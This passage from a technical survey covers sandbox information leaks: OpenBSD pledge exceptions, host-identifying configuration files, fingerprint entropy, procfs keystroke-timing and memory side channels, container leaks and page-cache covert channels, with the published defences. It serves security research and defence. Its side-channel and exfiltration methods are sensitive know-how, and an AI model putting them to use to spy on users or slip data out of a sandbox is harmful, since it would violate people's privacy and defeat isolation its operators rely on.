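Work on metadata permissions has also stalled. *landlock: Add support for chmod and chown system calls families* (Bencteux, April 2026) proposed two new permissions for files but not directories, one for changing a file's permissions and one for changing its owner. Noack pointed to a more ambitious set of patches from 2022 that would have added separate permissions for reading and writing metadata, but their developer had abandoned them. Bencteux agreed that the older work was more elaborate and depended on changes to several of the kernel's checks.

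The fix is still only planned more than four and a half years after Nainar's question, although Landlock has gained other features in the meantime. It can now control connections to Unix sockets (local communication endpoints that have a path), which Noack had listed as another gap in January. The abstract of *Update on Landlock* (Salaün and Noack, 2026), a conference talk on 8 October, mentions sockets, signals, threads, UDP and a roadmap, but not metadata. The Linux kernel's commit log for Landlock (2026) shows new restrictions on administrator privileges and namespaces on 20 October, but no permission for metadata or path lookup in September or October.

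### Hiding a path instead of refusing access

Linux users who need to hide files today can build a separate file tree for the confined program, containing only the directories they choose. Debian's *path_resolution(7)* mentions giving the process either a different root directory or an entirely private mount namespace, which is its own arrangement of the file systems it can see. If the program tries to `stat`, `chdir` to or open any other path, all three operations fail in the same way because the path does not exist in that tree.

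A rule that refuses access to a file leaves its path in the tree. The kernel can still find the file, so any system call that takes a path might reveal that it exists, and the policy has to cover all of those calls. If the program has a private tree without the file, the policy doesn't have to list them, and system calls added later won't find the file either. Noack thought that path control in Landlock could achieve the same result for someone who only wants to limit which directories are visible.

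Polatel (2024), replying to Salaün, explained that sydbox hides paths less for security than to ensure that a software package's build sees only the files it depends on, so that it cannot pick up a library that happens to be on the developer's machine. Polatel had not settled how hiding should work when a hidden directory lies on the way to an allowed one. If a program may use `/home/anna/thesis` but `/home/anna` is hidden, the kernel still has to pass through `anna` to reach the thesis.

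In a private tree, the operator can create an empty directory named `anna` and attach the thesis folder inside it. This hides the rest of Anna's files but leaves her login name visible. Attaching the folder at a neutral path such as `/work` hides the name too, but any script or settings file that contains the old path will fail. Programs may also misbehave when a file they expect is missing, as OpenBSD's manual warns.

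A private tree also doesn't hide the metadata of files that the operator includes. If the thesis folder is the real one, the program can see its real sizes, dates and owner. An operator can copy the files in and give every copy the same date, but this confuses build tools that compare dates.

The two methods work well together. The private tree hides whatever the program does not need, and Landlock can then make part of the rest read-only. The operator has to build the tree first, because Landlock does not let a program with file restrictions change its mounts. macOS has no equivalent of mount namespaces, so a Seatbelt policy can refuse a request for metadata but cannot give the program a different tree. A Mac user who wants one generally has to run the program in a virtual machine.

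## Time zone, language and account files: small grants that identify a host

A private file tree for a program must still include the files the program needs to run. Several of these are small files that describe the machine, such as its time zone, name servers and user accounts. Few people would call them secret, so policy authors often grant access to them without much thought. OpenBSD's pledge is the best-documented case, because its developers have revised the rules for these files several times since 2016 and have usually published their reasons.

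### Pledge's exceptions from 2016 to 2026

OpenBSD's pledge lets a program keep only certain groups of operations. OpenBSD's developers chose these groups by studying what many programs did through libc, the standard C library between most programs and the kernel. Some ordinary libc functions read system files, so the groups came with exceptions to allow this.

The first manual, OpenBSD's *PLEDGE(2)* of February 2016, describes the exceptions in version 5.9. A pledged program could open `/etc/localtime` and any file below `/usr/share/zoneinfo`, the directory of time zone tables, even if it had given up the right to open files. It could also request the host name, the domain name, the addresses of the network interfaces, the kernel version and the machine's sensor readings. Only programs that gave up everything except the ability to exit lacked these exceptions.

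Other exceptions came with particular promises, pledge's name for the groups a program asks to keep:

- With `dns`, a program could open `/etc/resolv.conf`, which lists the machine's name servers. Once it had done so, the kernel let it exchange messages with them.
- With `getpw`, it could read the files in `/etc` that list users and groups.
- With `tmppath`, it could create, read and write files in `/tmp`, the directory for temporary files.

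The `getpw` promise, which let a program look up user names, could also give it access to the network. Some organisations keep one list of accounts for all their machines and distribute it over the network with a service called YP. To support them, the kernel gave a program with this promise Internet access once it had opened YP's lock file.

OpenBSD removed this side effect in July 2022, according to commit messages on a source-code site run by DragonFly BSD. Libc stopped opening the lock file and began using a special system call that only sets up the YP connection. Theo de Raadt, who leads OpenBSD, reversed the last step the same day because the new path checks were too strict for machines that still had the old libc. The developers later used the same approach for the other files, giving libc separate access and then removing the access that every program could use.

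The time zone exception lasted much longer. The manual for version 7.8 still let every pledged program open the same files as in 2016, as OpenBSD documents. That changed in March 2026, after a report from David Leadbeater. On 2 March, OpenBSD (2026) changed the tool that maintains the list of shared libraries so that it no longer used `tmppath`, and warned that the kernel would soon drop the promise. Two days later, OpenBSD (2026) issued a fix that made three changes to pledge:

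- It blocked paths that use `..`, which means the parent directory, to lead out of the time zone directory.
- It stopped the kernel from rewriting paths into a standard form before checking them, since libc already supplies them in that form.
- It removed `tmppath`.

OpenBSD classed this as a security fix. In the commit message published with the patch (OpenBSD, 2026), de Raadt wrote that rewriting the paths had led to a "subtle problem", and loosely compared it to a race in which something changes between a check and its use. He also noted that code outside libc could reach the exception, so the kernel had to check the paths itself. The manual had always described the exception as covering files below the time zone directory, and the fix made the kernel enforce that limit.

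`tmppath` had survived mostly because removing it looked like a lot of work. De Raadt and Bob Beck had invented unveil after failing to make `tmppath` more general, but unveil was too different to be a drop-in replacement. When the developers tried to remove `tmppath`, they got it out of the base system within two weeks and fixed the 18 ports (third-party programs packaged for OpenBSD) that used it. A program that still requests it now gets an error.

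Most of these programs now use unveil to expose `/tmp`, along with promises to read, write and create files. A developer who adds the promises but forgets unveil gives the program access to the whole file system, subject to the usual file permissions, which is far more than `tmppath` allowed.

Version 7.9 (OpenBSD, 2026), released in May, went further and reserved the special files for libc. Libc's internal code can open them with a new system call, `__pledge_open`, while the rest of the program needs ordinary permission. Libc can only read the time zone, account and name-resolution files it opens this way, and it cannot pass the open files to another process. The list in the May 2026 edition of OpenBSD's *PLEDGE(2)* also includes the user's terminal and `/dev/null`, which discards whatever a program writes to it. The kernel blocks access to the password hash database but returns an error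 instead of killing the program.

This change restricted direct access to the files more than it restricted what a program can learn from them. A program can no longer read the whole raw account database, but one with `getpw` can still look up an account by name through libc. The date program still gets the local time and can compare it with UTC to work out the offset. A hostile program can make the same libc calls. According to the manual, unveil cannot stop libc from opening these files, so an operator who wants to hide the time zone needs another method.

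The change also caused problems for programs that bypass libc. *Issue 271* (2026) of the newsletter BSD Weekly reported that it particularly affected software written in Go, which often does libc's work itself. Developers can open the files before calling pledge, expose them with unveil or add a promise that allows reading files. The last option is tempting because it takes one word, but without unveil it lets a program that only needed the time zone read every file its user can read.

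### What the files reveal

Pledge's two original time zone exceptions differ greatly in how much they reveal. The directory `/usr/share/zoneinfo` holds hundreds of tables, but they are normally identical on every machine with the same version of the system. Reading all of them reveals the version and perhaps a little about how the machine is maintained. In May 2025, for example, OpenBSD replaced some incorrect time zone files in version 7.7, so the tables can show whether an administrator has installed that fix.

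`/etc/localtime` is a single file, but it records the time zone chosen for this machine. It is often a link to one of the time zone tables, with a name such as `Pacific/Auckland`. That name usually identifies a country or part of one, whereas the current offset from UTC only narrows the location to a band that may cross dozens of countries. Access to this one file can therefore reveal more about the host than access to all the tables, so the number of files a grant covers is a poor measure of its risk.

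A **language setting** often includes a country, such as `en_NZ` for New Zealand English. Pledge's list contains no language files, but a program usually inherits the setting in an environment variable, which is in its memory before it calls pledge. The setting is better evidence about the user than about the machine. For example, a computer in Auckland that is set to Finnish probably belongs to someone from Finland.

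People often choose informative **host names**. A laptop may carry its owner's first name, and a company may name its machines after an office or a department. A host name can also be unique, which is enough to identify the machine. Pledged programs get the name from the kernel rather than from a file, so restricting file access does not hide it.

**Resolver files** describe the network. `/etc/resolv.conf` lists name servers and can contain a search domain, which the resolver adds to short names such as "payroll". On an office computer this is usually the company's own domain, so a single line can identify the employer. The hosts file may list internal machines by name. The `dns` grant also covers `/etc/services` and `/etc/protocols`, which are standard tables of port and protocol numbers and reveal almost nothing about a particular host.

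Account files list login names, home directories and often people's full names. Many server programs run under their own accounts, so the list also hints at what software is installed. Group membership can show who administers the machine. On a network with YP or a similar directory service, `getpw` also allows lookups in the shared database, so a confined program may be able to learn about colleagues who have never used the computer.

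### Adding up the bits

Several of these values together reveal more than any one of them. A value shared by a fraction *p* of machines gives log₂(1/*p*) bits of information. If one machine in 16 has the host's time zone and one in 32 has its language setting, the time zone gives log₂ 16 = 4 bits and the language gives log₂ 32 = 5 bits. If the two were independent, one machine in 512 would have both, and together they would give 9 bits.

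Time zone and language are correlated, because people in the same time zone often speak the same language. If one in 16 machines has a given time zone, and one in four of those has a given language setting, then 1/64 of all machines have both, which amounts to 6 bits. A program that already has the time zone gains 2 bits from the language, instead of the 5 it would gain if the two were independent. Out of a million machines, about 15,600 would match both values, compared with about 2,000 if they were independent.

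In general, the program should add the bits from the first value to the bits from the second among machines that share the first:

log₂(1/*p*(A)) + log₂(1/*p*(B given A))

For an unusual machine, this total can be higher than the simple sum. Suppose one machine in 1,024 worldwide uses Finnish, but only one in 4,096 in the host's time zone does. Finnish alone gives 10 bits, and adding the time zone's 4 bits gives 14. The correct total is 4 + 12 = 16 bits, because the combination is rarer than it would be if language and time zone were independent.

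Researchers usually report entropy, the average number of bits over a whole population. To calculate it, they multiply the bits for each possible value by the fraction of machines that have that value, then add up the results. Correlation between settings can only make their combined entropy lower than the sum of their separate entropies. Low entropy means that a typical machine is hard to single out, but one with a rare combination, such as Finnish language settings and an Auckland time zone, can still be easy to identify.

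### Evidence from web browsers

The best evidence that harmless values can identify a system when combined comes from research on browser fingerprinting. A website can read a browser's time zone, language, screen size, fonts and many other settings, which help it display pages properly. It can also combine these settings into a fingerprint and recognise the browser later without storing anything on the user's computer.

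The first large study was Eckersley's *How Unique Is Your Web Browser?* (2010). Visitors let a test website collect their browser settings, and in two weeks it gathered more than 470,000 fingerprints, of which 83.6% were unique. Eckersley estimated that the fingerprints contained at least 18.1 bits of entropy, which means that a randomly chosen browser would at best share its fingerprint with one in 286,777 other browsers.

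Mozilla reproduces the study's figures for individual settings. The time zone gave 3.04 bits on average, the screen resolution 4.83 and the list of fonts 13.9. The list of plugins gave the most, at 15.4 bits, and whether the browser accepted cookies gave the least, at 0.353 bits.

The eight figures add up to nearly 56 bits, three times Eckersley's total of 18.1. Part of the gap comes from correlation, since someone who installs one design program may get a dozen new fonts and a plugin with it. The sample size also limits the total. Even if all 470,000 fingerprints were different, the measured entropy would be log₂ 470,000, or about 18.8 bits, which is one reason to treat 18.1 bits as a minimum.

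The size of a sample limits how much entropy can be measured. *What Browsers Do in the Shaders* (2026), a study of an interface that gives web pages access to the graphics processor, used records from 1,095 participants. Their conventional browser fingerprints had 10.089 bits of entropy, just under the maximum of 10.097 for a sample of that size. The entropy across all browsers could be much higher, but it can't be measured from so few records.

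Later researchers got very different results with larger samples. The table gives the figures from the summary in *Assessing Web Fingerprinting Risk* (Bacis, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2024).

| Study | Source of the fingerprints | Number of fingerprints | Share that were unique |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eckersley, 2010 | Test website, two weeks | Over 470,000 | 83.6% |
| Laperdrix and colleagues, 2016 | Test website, one year | Over 118,000 | 89.4% |
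| Gómez-Boix and colleagues, 2018 | Popular French website | Over 2 million | 33.6% |
| Andriamilanto and colleagues, 2021 | The same French website, six months | Over 4 million | 81% |

Test websites attract people who care about privacy and may have unusual settings, which could explain why Gómez-Boix and colleagues found so few unique fingerprints among visitors to an ordinary website. Andriamilanto and colleagues found that 81% of fingerprints were unique on the same site, but they collected 216 attributes of each browser instead of 17. The number of attributes therefore probably matters at least as much as the audience. *How Unique is Whose Web Browser?* (2024) notes that the entropy of individual attributes also varied between studies, possibly because the populations differed. Eckersley's 3.04 bits for the time zone, for example, applies to visitors to one website in 2010. A website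 whose visitors all lived in one country would get a lower figure.

Bacis and colleagues, who work at Google, tried to avoid both problems by studying ordinary browsing. They used data from millions of Chrome users who had agreed to share it, covering more than 100,000 websites. Their list had 5,383 possible requests for information across 161 browser interfaces. Chrome recorded an answer only when a website had asked for it, so the results show what websites collected, not everything they could have collected.

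The researchers also had to avoid fingerprinting their own subjects. Chrome disguised each value before sending it, and each browser reported only a sample of its values, chosen so that Google never received more than 20 bits about any one device. Nobody had a complete fingerprint to measure, so the researchers had to estimate the total from single values and pairs of values.

Their method adds up the entropy of each value, then subtracts the overlap between pairs of values, called mutual information. In the time zone and language example, the overlap for that one machine is 9 − 6 = 3 bits. The researchers subtracted the overlap only for pairs that form a tree, a network without loops, because this guarantees that the result is never lower than the true entropy. Language overlapped heavily with keyboard layout, since manufacturers often design a layout for a particular language. Language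 also correlated with screen size.

Even after these subtractions, many websites collected a lot of identifying information. Bacis and colleagues added up the entropy that each of the 10,000 most popular sites collected about a browser over four weeks. Nearly all sites collected either far less than 20 bits or far more. If values were spread evenly over a billion users, 20 bits would leave about a thousand candidates and 30 bits would leave one. Sites whose scripts showed known signs of fingerprinting also tended to collect more entropy, which supports using entropy as a measure of risk.

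The study's entropy estimates are upper bounds, so the true entropy may be lower. But the researchers discarded any value that fewer than 50 browsers reported, and rare values identify people best. They also studied only signed-in Chrome users who shared their data, and such users may differ from everyone else. All of these studies found that settings of little interest on their own can together greatly narrow the set of candidates, so the evidence for that general point is still strong, though the exact number of bits is much less certain.

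### Where the comparison with a sandbox fails

A website sees many visitors, so it can count how common each value is. A confined program usually sees only one host, so it needs that information in advance. It also has to send its findings out before anyone else can use them, which is harder in a sandbox without network access. But it may not need much information to identify its target. A program that behaves differently on one company's computers only has to recognise that company, and the search domain in `/etc/resolv.conf` may be enough.

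The comparison group is also smaller. Browser studies compare a machine with a large part of the web, whereas a program that has identified the company only has to distinguish between that company's machines. *Privacy-Friendly Cohort Determination* (2026), a paper on advertising to employees, reports that seniority and job function together singled out 16.3% of employees within their own organisation, and 75.8% in firms with fewer than 20 people. The same arithmetic applies to computers. Three bits may be enough to pick out one of eight machines in a small office, although they mean little among a billion.

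In a data centre, an operator may start a thousand servers from one disk image, all set to UTC and English. A program cannot then use time zone or language to tell the servers apart, but it can still learn what kind of environment it is in. *FP-Agent* (2026) compared the browser fingerprints of AI agents that browse the web. Some agents stood out because of the remote environments they ran in. Most of those tested on a Mac reported the Mac's own screen size and number of processor cores. A fingerprint may therefore identify the service that runs the agent if it comes from a remote environment, or help identify the user if it comes from the user's computer.

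Measuring identifiability in bits also ignores what a value means. A browser fingerprint can be a meaningless string, because a website only has to recognise it again, but account and resolver files contain readable information. A company search domain shared by 50,000 computers gives fewer bits than a random serial number, but it discloses where the user works. A policy author who counted only bits would rank the serial number as the greater risk, even if nobody else could connect it to a person.

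A sandboxed program may be able to identify a host more precisely than the browser figures suggest, because ordinary incidental permissions may let it read the host name and the list of accounts, which browsers normally withhold from web pages. These values may also last longer than browser attributes. A laptop may keep the same host name and login name for as long as its owner uses it, while many browser attributes change whenever the browser updates. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on web tracking, reports that 80% of browser fingerprints change within ten days, although Andriamilanto and colleagues found that more than 90% of the individual attributes stayed the same for six months. Both can be true, because a change to any one attribute changes the whole fingerprint.

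## System status files: what the kernel reports about other programs

The kernel publishes figures that change by the second, such as the amount of free memory and the number of bytes an app has received. Ordinary programs read these figures to decide how much memory to use or to show the user what is running. A sandboxed program that reads them repeatedly can work out what other programs and their users are doing.

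### Procfs, sysfs and sysctl

Linux publishes most of these figures as virtual files, which are not stored on disk. The kernel generates their contents from its own records when a program reads them. Procfs, usually at `/proc`, has a directory for each running process, with files that give its name, memory use and processor time. It also has files about the machine as a whole. Sysfs, at `/sys`, describes devices and drivers, including the temperature of each processor core. Sysctl is an interface for reading and changing kernel parameters. Linux presents these parameters as files under `/proc/sys`, while programs on macOS and FreeBSD access them through a system call. The system parameters that Apple's WebKit profile lists by name are sysctl values.

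Many everyday tools depend on these interfaces. On Linux, `ps` reads procfs to list the running processes, and `top` reads it to rank them by resource use. The standard C library reads sysfs to count the processors. The Java virtual machine checks the available memory before deciding how much to claim. Some programs read only information about themselves. *Memento* (Jana and Shmatikov, 2012) found that six of the 30 apps in a standard Android installation used procfs, all to look up their own command lines.

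Removing the files would not necessarily remove the information. FreeBSD's developers deprecated procfs and stopped mounting it by default, but people still wanted `ps` and `top`, so the kernel supplies the same data through system calls. Jana and Shmatikov point out that a spying program on such a system can run `ps` or make the same system calls itself.

How much a value reveals depends largely on what it describes. A program's own memory use reveals little that the program could not work out anyway. Values about the whole machine, such as the time since it started, can identify the host, and many of them also change with the activity of other programs. If free memory drops by 300 megabytes while the confined program is idle, something else has just started or loaded a lot of data. Values about another process are the most revealing because they link activity to a specific process.

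### Keystrokes from a process's status file

*Peeping Tom in the Neighborhood* (Zhang and Wang, 2009) showed that one user of a shared Linux machine could detect when another user pressed each key. The leak came from the status file for each process, which every user could read. The file included the stack pointer, a memory address that changes as a program moves from one function to another. A text editor runs much the same functions each time it handles a key, so the address goes through a recognisable series of values. A program on another processor core could read the file often enough to catch part of the series.

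For the text editor vim, the recovered keystroke timings were within a millisecond of the real ones. The method caught every keystroke in vim and in SSH, a program for logging in to remote machines, when processor use was at most 10%. In the graphical editor Gedit, it began to miss keystrokes once other programs used more than 2% of the processor. But many real servers are lightly loaded. Zhang and Wang monitored three for 72 hours and found that processor use was below 3.2% for 90% of the time.

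Timings are useful to an eavesdropper because the gap between two keystrokes depends on which keys are pressed. Wagner (2009) estimated in *Security*, a discussion of the study on the Linux kernel mailing list, that a touch typist takes up to about 150 milliseconds between keys typed with alternating hands, and 150 to 300 with the same hand. Zhang and Wang tested three random eight-character passwords made from 15 possible keys. With 50 timed entries of each password, they reduced the number of candidates an attacker would have to try by a factor of 250 to 2,000, or about 8 to 11 bits. This makes guessing much faster but does not reveal the password. The test also covered only three passwords, and the model was trained on 45 timings of every pair of keys. A real attacker would need samples of the victim's own typing.

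All eight Linux distributions that Zhang and Wang checked published the stack pointer. When Wagner asked the kernel developers if they planned a defence, Amerigo Wang replied that a recent change already hid the value from unprivileged users. The distributions in the study presumably had older kernels. Few people objected to the change, since administrators rarely look at stack pointers.

Other values were harder to give up. Theodore Tso, a Linux developer, was nearly certain that an eavesdropper could get the same timings from a file that shows which kernel function a process is waiting in. Administrators use that file to find out why a program is stuck, and Tso expected that if only root could read it, some would find the restriction too much trouble and turn it off. He suggested adding random delays for anyone who read the file too often, with a limit of at least 20 reads a minute because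 `top` refreshes every three seconds. Another developer, Pavel Machek, thought this would require complex bookkeeping and asked whether the file was worth keeping. Tso also noticed that the last-access time of a user's terminal, an ordinary piece of path metadata, was precise enough to worry about.

Robert Watson, a FreeBSD developer, placed the remaining leaks in the same category as covert channels, which no mainstream Unix system was built to withstand. Wagner agreed that nobody could stop two cooperating programs from communicating on such a system, but argued that this was no reason to let one program spy on input that another was meant to keep private. His argument supports removing values one at a time, even if there are always more to remove.

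Three years later, Jana and Shmatikov recovered keystroke timings on Linux to within about two milliseconds. Instead of the stack pointer, they used the number of times the kernel had given a process a turn on the processor. A command-line program waits while nobody types, so each keystroke adds a predictable number of turns. They did not reconstruct the typed text. The 2009 fix had worked as intended, but the kernel still published other values that changed with each keystroke.

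### Websites recognised from memory use

Jana and Shmatikov focused mainly on web browsing. A browser's memory use rises and falls as it loads a page, in a pattern that depends on the page's images and scripts. They used Chrome, Firefox and Android's browser to load front pages from a list of the 100,000 most popular websites, and recorded the browser's memory use over time. Between 30% and 50% of the pages, depending on the browser, produced patterns that were similar from visit to visit and unlike those of any other page in the test.

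Advertisements and other changing content could disturb a distinctive pattern and prevent recognition. With a matching rule strict enough to avoid any false match, the researchers recognised about a quarter of the distinctive pages on every visit, and about three quarters on at least one visit in five. A spy could therefore recognise roughly one popular front page in ten every time. These figures assume that the victim visits only pages in the test set. The real web is far larger, so some pages outside that set would probably match by accident.

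The patterns carried over well between computers. Twenty saved pages gave identical results on ten machines that had different processors and amounts of memory but ran the same version of Linux. A heavy background load didn't protect the victim, because it slowed the browser more than the spying program.

Memory use also revealed what people did within a site. It rose noticeably when someone logged in to a dating site, and the lack of a separate process for advertisements suggested that the person had a paid account. On a medical site, memory use rose by different amounts depending on which illness the person clicked.

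Chrome was easier for other programs to monitor than Firefox because it ran each site in its own process to protect sites from one another. Firefox then used one process for everything, so memory left over from earlier pages obscured the pattern of memory use for later ones. Jana and Shmatikov could not make the attack work on a browser written in Java, because Java manages memory internally and few of the changes are visible to the kernel. They also suggested that Android could stop publishing memory figures, which was unlikely to affect existing apps but would break some existing utilities.

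### Health conditions and identities on Android

Android runs every app under its own user account, so apps normally cannot read one another's files. But in 2013 any app could read how many bytes every other app had sent and received. Hundreds of apps used these counters to help people track their mobile data use. In *Identity, Location, Disease and More*, Zhou, Demetriou and colleagues tested what an app could infer from the counters without asking the user for any permissions.

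One target was the mobile app of WebMD, a medical information service. The app exchanged messages of slightly different lengths depending on which of 204 health conditions the user selected. The researchers' app identified the selected condition in all 204 cases, although it had no access to the messages.

The researchers also looked at Twitter, whose byte counter showed when the phone's owner posted. The phone published only times and byte counts, but posts were public, so the researchers could search Twitter for accounts that had posted in the same city at the same moments. They identified their own test account from three posts in Urbana, Illinois (population about 42,000), five in Bloomington, Indiana, and nine in Chicago.

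A procfs file also gave the hardware address of the Wi-Fi access point the phone was using. When a commercial database listed that address, it located the phone to within 528 feet, and often to within a few feet. The database was useful for only 32 of the 315 access points the team collected, so this part of the attack would often have failed in 2013.

The researchers did not want to break the data-monitoring apps, so they tried rounding the WebMD app's counters to the nearest multiple of a fixed number of bytes.

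| Counters rounded to a multiple of | Conditions still identifiable, out of 204 |
| --- | --- |
| 16 bytes | 201 |
| 64 bytes | 170 |
| 128 bytes | 85 |
| 256 bytes | 32 |
| 512 bytes | 10 |
| 1,024 bytes | 1 |

The one condition that remained identifiable had an unusually long description. Rounding to 1,024 bytes changes a counter by at most 512 bytes, which hardly matters to someone with a data allowance of several gigabytes. But an app whose pages differ by tens of kilobytes would need much coarser rounding. Zhou and colleagues therefore proposed letting each app choose whether Android hid its counters, rounded them, released them only occasionally or left them unchanged.

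*Exploiting Data-Usage Statistics for Website*, a later study of the same counters, reported that apps could still read one another's memory-usage and data-usage figures in 2016. Android 7.0, released that August, hid each app's process directories from other apps.

### Why containers leak

A container has its own process list, so its `/proc` directory contains no entries for processes in other containers. This blocks the methods that rely on another process's status file. Methods that rely on files about the whole machine can still work, because many of those files report on parts of the kernel that have no namespace.

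Resource limits do not hide these values. *Threat Modeling and Security Analysis of Containers* (Wong, Chekole and colleagues, 2021) explains that containers divide memory and processor time using control groups, which are separate from namespaces. A control group can limit a container to two gigabytes of memory, but the usual memory file will still show that the host has 64.

*ContainerLeaks* (Gao, Gu and colleagues, 2017) searched for files that leak information about the host by comparing procfs and sysfs files inside a container with the same files on its host. Where both copies showed the same kernel data, the file exposed the host's values to the container. The paper lists 21 such files and groups of files. It then checked for them in five commercial clouds that ran different customers' containers on a shared kernel, and found most of them. One provider had changed several files so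 that customers saw only the processors and memory assigned to them.

The team traced the leaks to two causes in the kernel's code. Some code ignored an existing namespace. For example, a file about network priorities always listed the host's network devices, even though the container had its own set. Other parts of the kernel, such as the driver that reports the processor's energy use, had no namespace at all. Gao and colleagues attributed the gaps to low priority, the difficulty of the work and maintainers' reluctance to accept drastic changes.

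Gao and colleagues found 17 files that could uniquely identify a host. One contains a random string that the kernel generates each time it starts, and another gives the time since the machine started and how long its processors have been idle. These values differ even between servers built from the same disk image. The list of loaded kernel modules also leaks, but they considered it hard to exploit because most servers in a data centre probably have the same modules.

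In a cloud, a customer who can identify the host can find out whether two containers share a machine. This matters because many attacks on a neighbour require the attacker to be on the same machine. In one case, the leak also bypassed the container's separate process list. A file meant for debugging the kernel's scheduler, which decides which process runs next, listed the active processes on the whole host, including those in other customers' containers.

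Containers could only read these files, but that was enough to make an attack on a data centre's power supply more effective. Data centres often install less power capacity than all their servers could draw at once, because the servers are rarely all busy together. A customer who follows the host's energy readings can add load when the neighbours are already busy. In a test on eight servers, two bursts timed this way pushed power use to 1,359 watts, while nine bursts at regular intervals reached 1,280. The researchers did not try to cause a power cut.

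Two cooperating containers can also use the shared figures as a covert channel. *Information Leakages of Docker Containers* (2023) studied signalling through memory statistics in Docker, the most widely used container software. The kernel measures memory use for the receiver, which should make the signal easier to read than in Lampson's load example, where the receiver had to infer the message from its own speed. The study proposed stricter container settings, a mechanism that disrupts the channel while the containers run, and monitoring of system calls to detect the signalling.

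### What operators and kernel developers can hide

**Hidden process lists.** Linux can mount procfs with the `hidepid` option, which stops users from reading one another's process directories or hides those directories. It is off by default, and turning it on can break monitoring tools that need to see every process. FreeBSD has similar settings, but Watson warned that administrators must also restrict logs and accounting data for the policy to be fully effective. `hidepid` generally separates users, so it gives little protection when a sandboxed program runs under the account of the person it might spy on. Giving the program a separate process list, as a container does, works in that case too.

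Neither method hides totals for the whole machine, such as total free memory. Jana and Shmatikov expected these values to reveal less about a particular program, because every other program adds noise. The risk is probably greatest on a personal computer where the confined program and one browser are the only busy processes.

A container runtime, the software that sets up and starts containers, can mask a file, covering it so that programs inside the container find nothing useful there. It can also use an access-control system such as AppArmor to refuse reads. Neither requires changing the kernel, so an operator can act as soon as someone reports a leak. Gao and colleagues recommended masking as a quick first response and reported their findings to Docker and the cloud providers. Docker has since added the scheduler's debugging file, the kernel's list of timers and the energy readings to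 its default masks, all of which were on the researchers' list.

Like any blocklist, masking covers only the files that someone has found to leak, and a new kernel version or device driver may add more. Masking a file can also break programs that need it, which is why runtimes leave commonly used files, such as the one listing memory totals, readable. A mask also protects a file only if the runtime applies it correctly, and runtimes have not always done so.

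The kernel could give each container figures for that container alone, which would be enough for a program that needs to know how much memory it has. Gao and colleagues modified a kernel to do this for energy use. It estimated each container's use from its processor activity, adjusted the estimates against the hardware's reading, and gave each container only its own figure. Containers could still monitor their own consumption, and the researchers measured a trivial loss of performance. But the model applies only to energy. Kernel developers would have to define a container's share of every other value, and for some, such as the number of hardware interrupts, there may be no obvious definition.

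More recent work suggests that these defences are still incomplete. In *Exploiting and Mitigating Information Leakage at the Container-Kernel Interface*, Dipta, Marin and colleagues (2025) found new leaks that persisted even in hardened containers. They used them to detect containers on the same machine and recognise what those containers were running. The tests included serverless clouds, where customers supply code and the provider decides which machine runs it. These customers have little control over who shares the kernel with them, so they depend on the provider's masks. Giving each customer a separate virtual machine avoids most of these leaks, because the status files then describe that customer's own kernel.

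## Side channels and covert channels through shared resources

Customers in separate virtual machines don't share a kernel's status files, but they may still share a disk and the host memory that caches its data. One customer can sometimes learn what another is doing from how long a read takes, or from whether part of a file is already in memory. Permission to read a system library or save a file to disk can be enough to do this, even if the system publishes no usage figures.

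### Storage channels and timing channels

*Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (Kemmerer, 1983) divides covert channels into storage channels and timing channels, a different division from Lampson's. In a storage channel, the sender changes a stored item, such as a file lock, and the receiver detects the new value. In a timing channel, the sender changes how long something takes, and the receiver measures the delay. Both kinds need a shared resource and a way for the sender and receiver to synchronize, and a timing channel also needs a clock.

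An operating system can close a storage channel by not returning the value to the receiver, but a timing channel stays open for as long as the two programs share the resource and the receiver can measure time.

The page cache, which does not fit neatly into either kind, is spare memory where every major operating system keeps recently used parts of files, because memory is much faster than a disk. The cache holds files in pages of 4 kilobytes, and if ten programs use the same library, they normally share one copy. Whether a particular page is in memory therefore depends on what every program on the machine has been doing.

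Until 2019, Linux let any program use a system call named `mincore` to ask which pages of a readable file were in memory. The answer is yes or no for each page and involves no clock, so by Kemmerer's criteria this is a storage channel. But a program can also find out by timing a read of the page. In *Eviction Notice*, a paper presented in February 2026, Neela, Juffinger and colleagues measured 0.86 microseconds for a page in memory and about 47 microseconds for one on disk. This method is a timing channel, although the sender, the resource and the message are the same.

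Whether the page cache is a storage channel or a timing channel therefore depends on how the receiver reads it. Spying blurs the distinction further, because a program that watches someone type can repeatedly check a stored value to learn when it changes. A developer who thinks of the page cache only as a storage channel will remove the query but leave the timing difference, which is roughly what happened on Linux.

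### The page cache

*Page Cache Attacks* (Gruss, Kraft and colleagues, 2019) describes a covert channel between two programs on one Linux machine. The sender controlled which pages of large shared files were in memory, and the receiver checked which ones were there. The channel carried 7.04 kilobytes per second on average, with fewer than one wrong bit in three million. The researchers then put each program in its own sandbox, with no network, no outgoing messages to other programs and read-only access to files, but this had no measurable effect on the channel. The channel needed only permission to read ordinary files, which most programs need to start.

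The covert channel was faster on Windows, at about 100 kilobytes per second on one computer and 273 on another. Windows reported how many processes were currently using a page, and the sender could change that number.

A sender whose network access is blocked can still reach a receiver on another computer. In a further test, the sender ran on a machine with a public web server and could read the files that the server offered. A computer elsewhere downloaded one of those files and timed the reply, which came sooner if the file was in memory. This channel carried 7.74 bits per second when the server had a hard disk and 3.08 when it had a solid-state drive, with error rates of 0.2% and 0.35%. The two computers were only a few network hops apart, so a greater distance would probably reduce the rate.

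Gruss and colleagues also used the cache to spy on programs that did not cooperate. They detected when a password window opened and when the user pressed a key. They could follow about 6.7 events per second on Linux, enough for most typists, and 223 on Windows. One web framework generated temporary passwords from the current time. The researchers detected when it read the clock and used this to narrow each password down to about 4,000 candidates, which included the real one in 85% of test runs. The framework's developers then fixed the flaw.

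The remedy was to restrict the query, which hardly any program needed, unlike the permission to read libraries. Gruss and colleagues logged `mincore` calls on a desktop computer during five hours of ordinary work and found none. Linux restricted the call in 2019, so that a program gets a useful answer only if it has administrator privileges or could modify the file. Microsoft agreed to stop reporting how many processes use a page and to require a stronger permission for looking at another process.

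The Linux fix soon proved incomplete. Containers that start from the same image share its read-only files, and a union mount combines those files with a private writable layer into a single file tree for each container. *Union Buster* (Boskov, Radami and colleagues, 2022) showed that this arrangement brought the leak back, even on fully patched kernels. A container could learn about its neighbours or carry data out of one of them. The paper traced the problem to the sharing that makes containers efficient and offered only partial mitigations.

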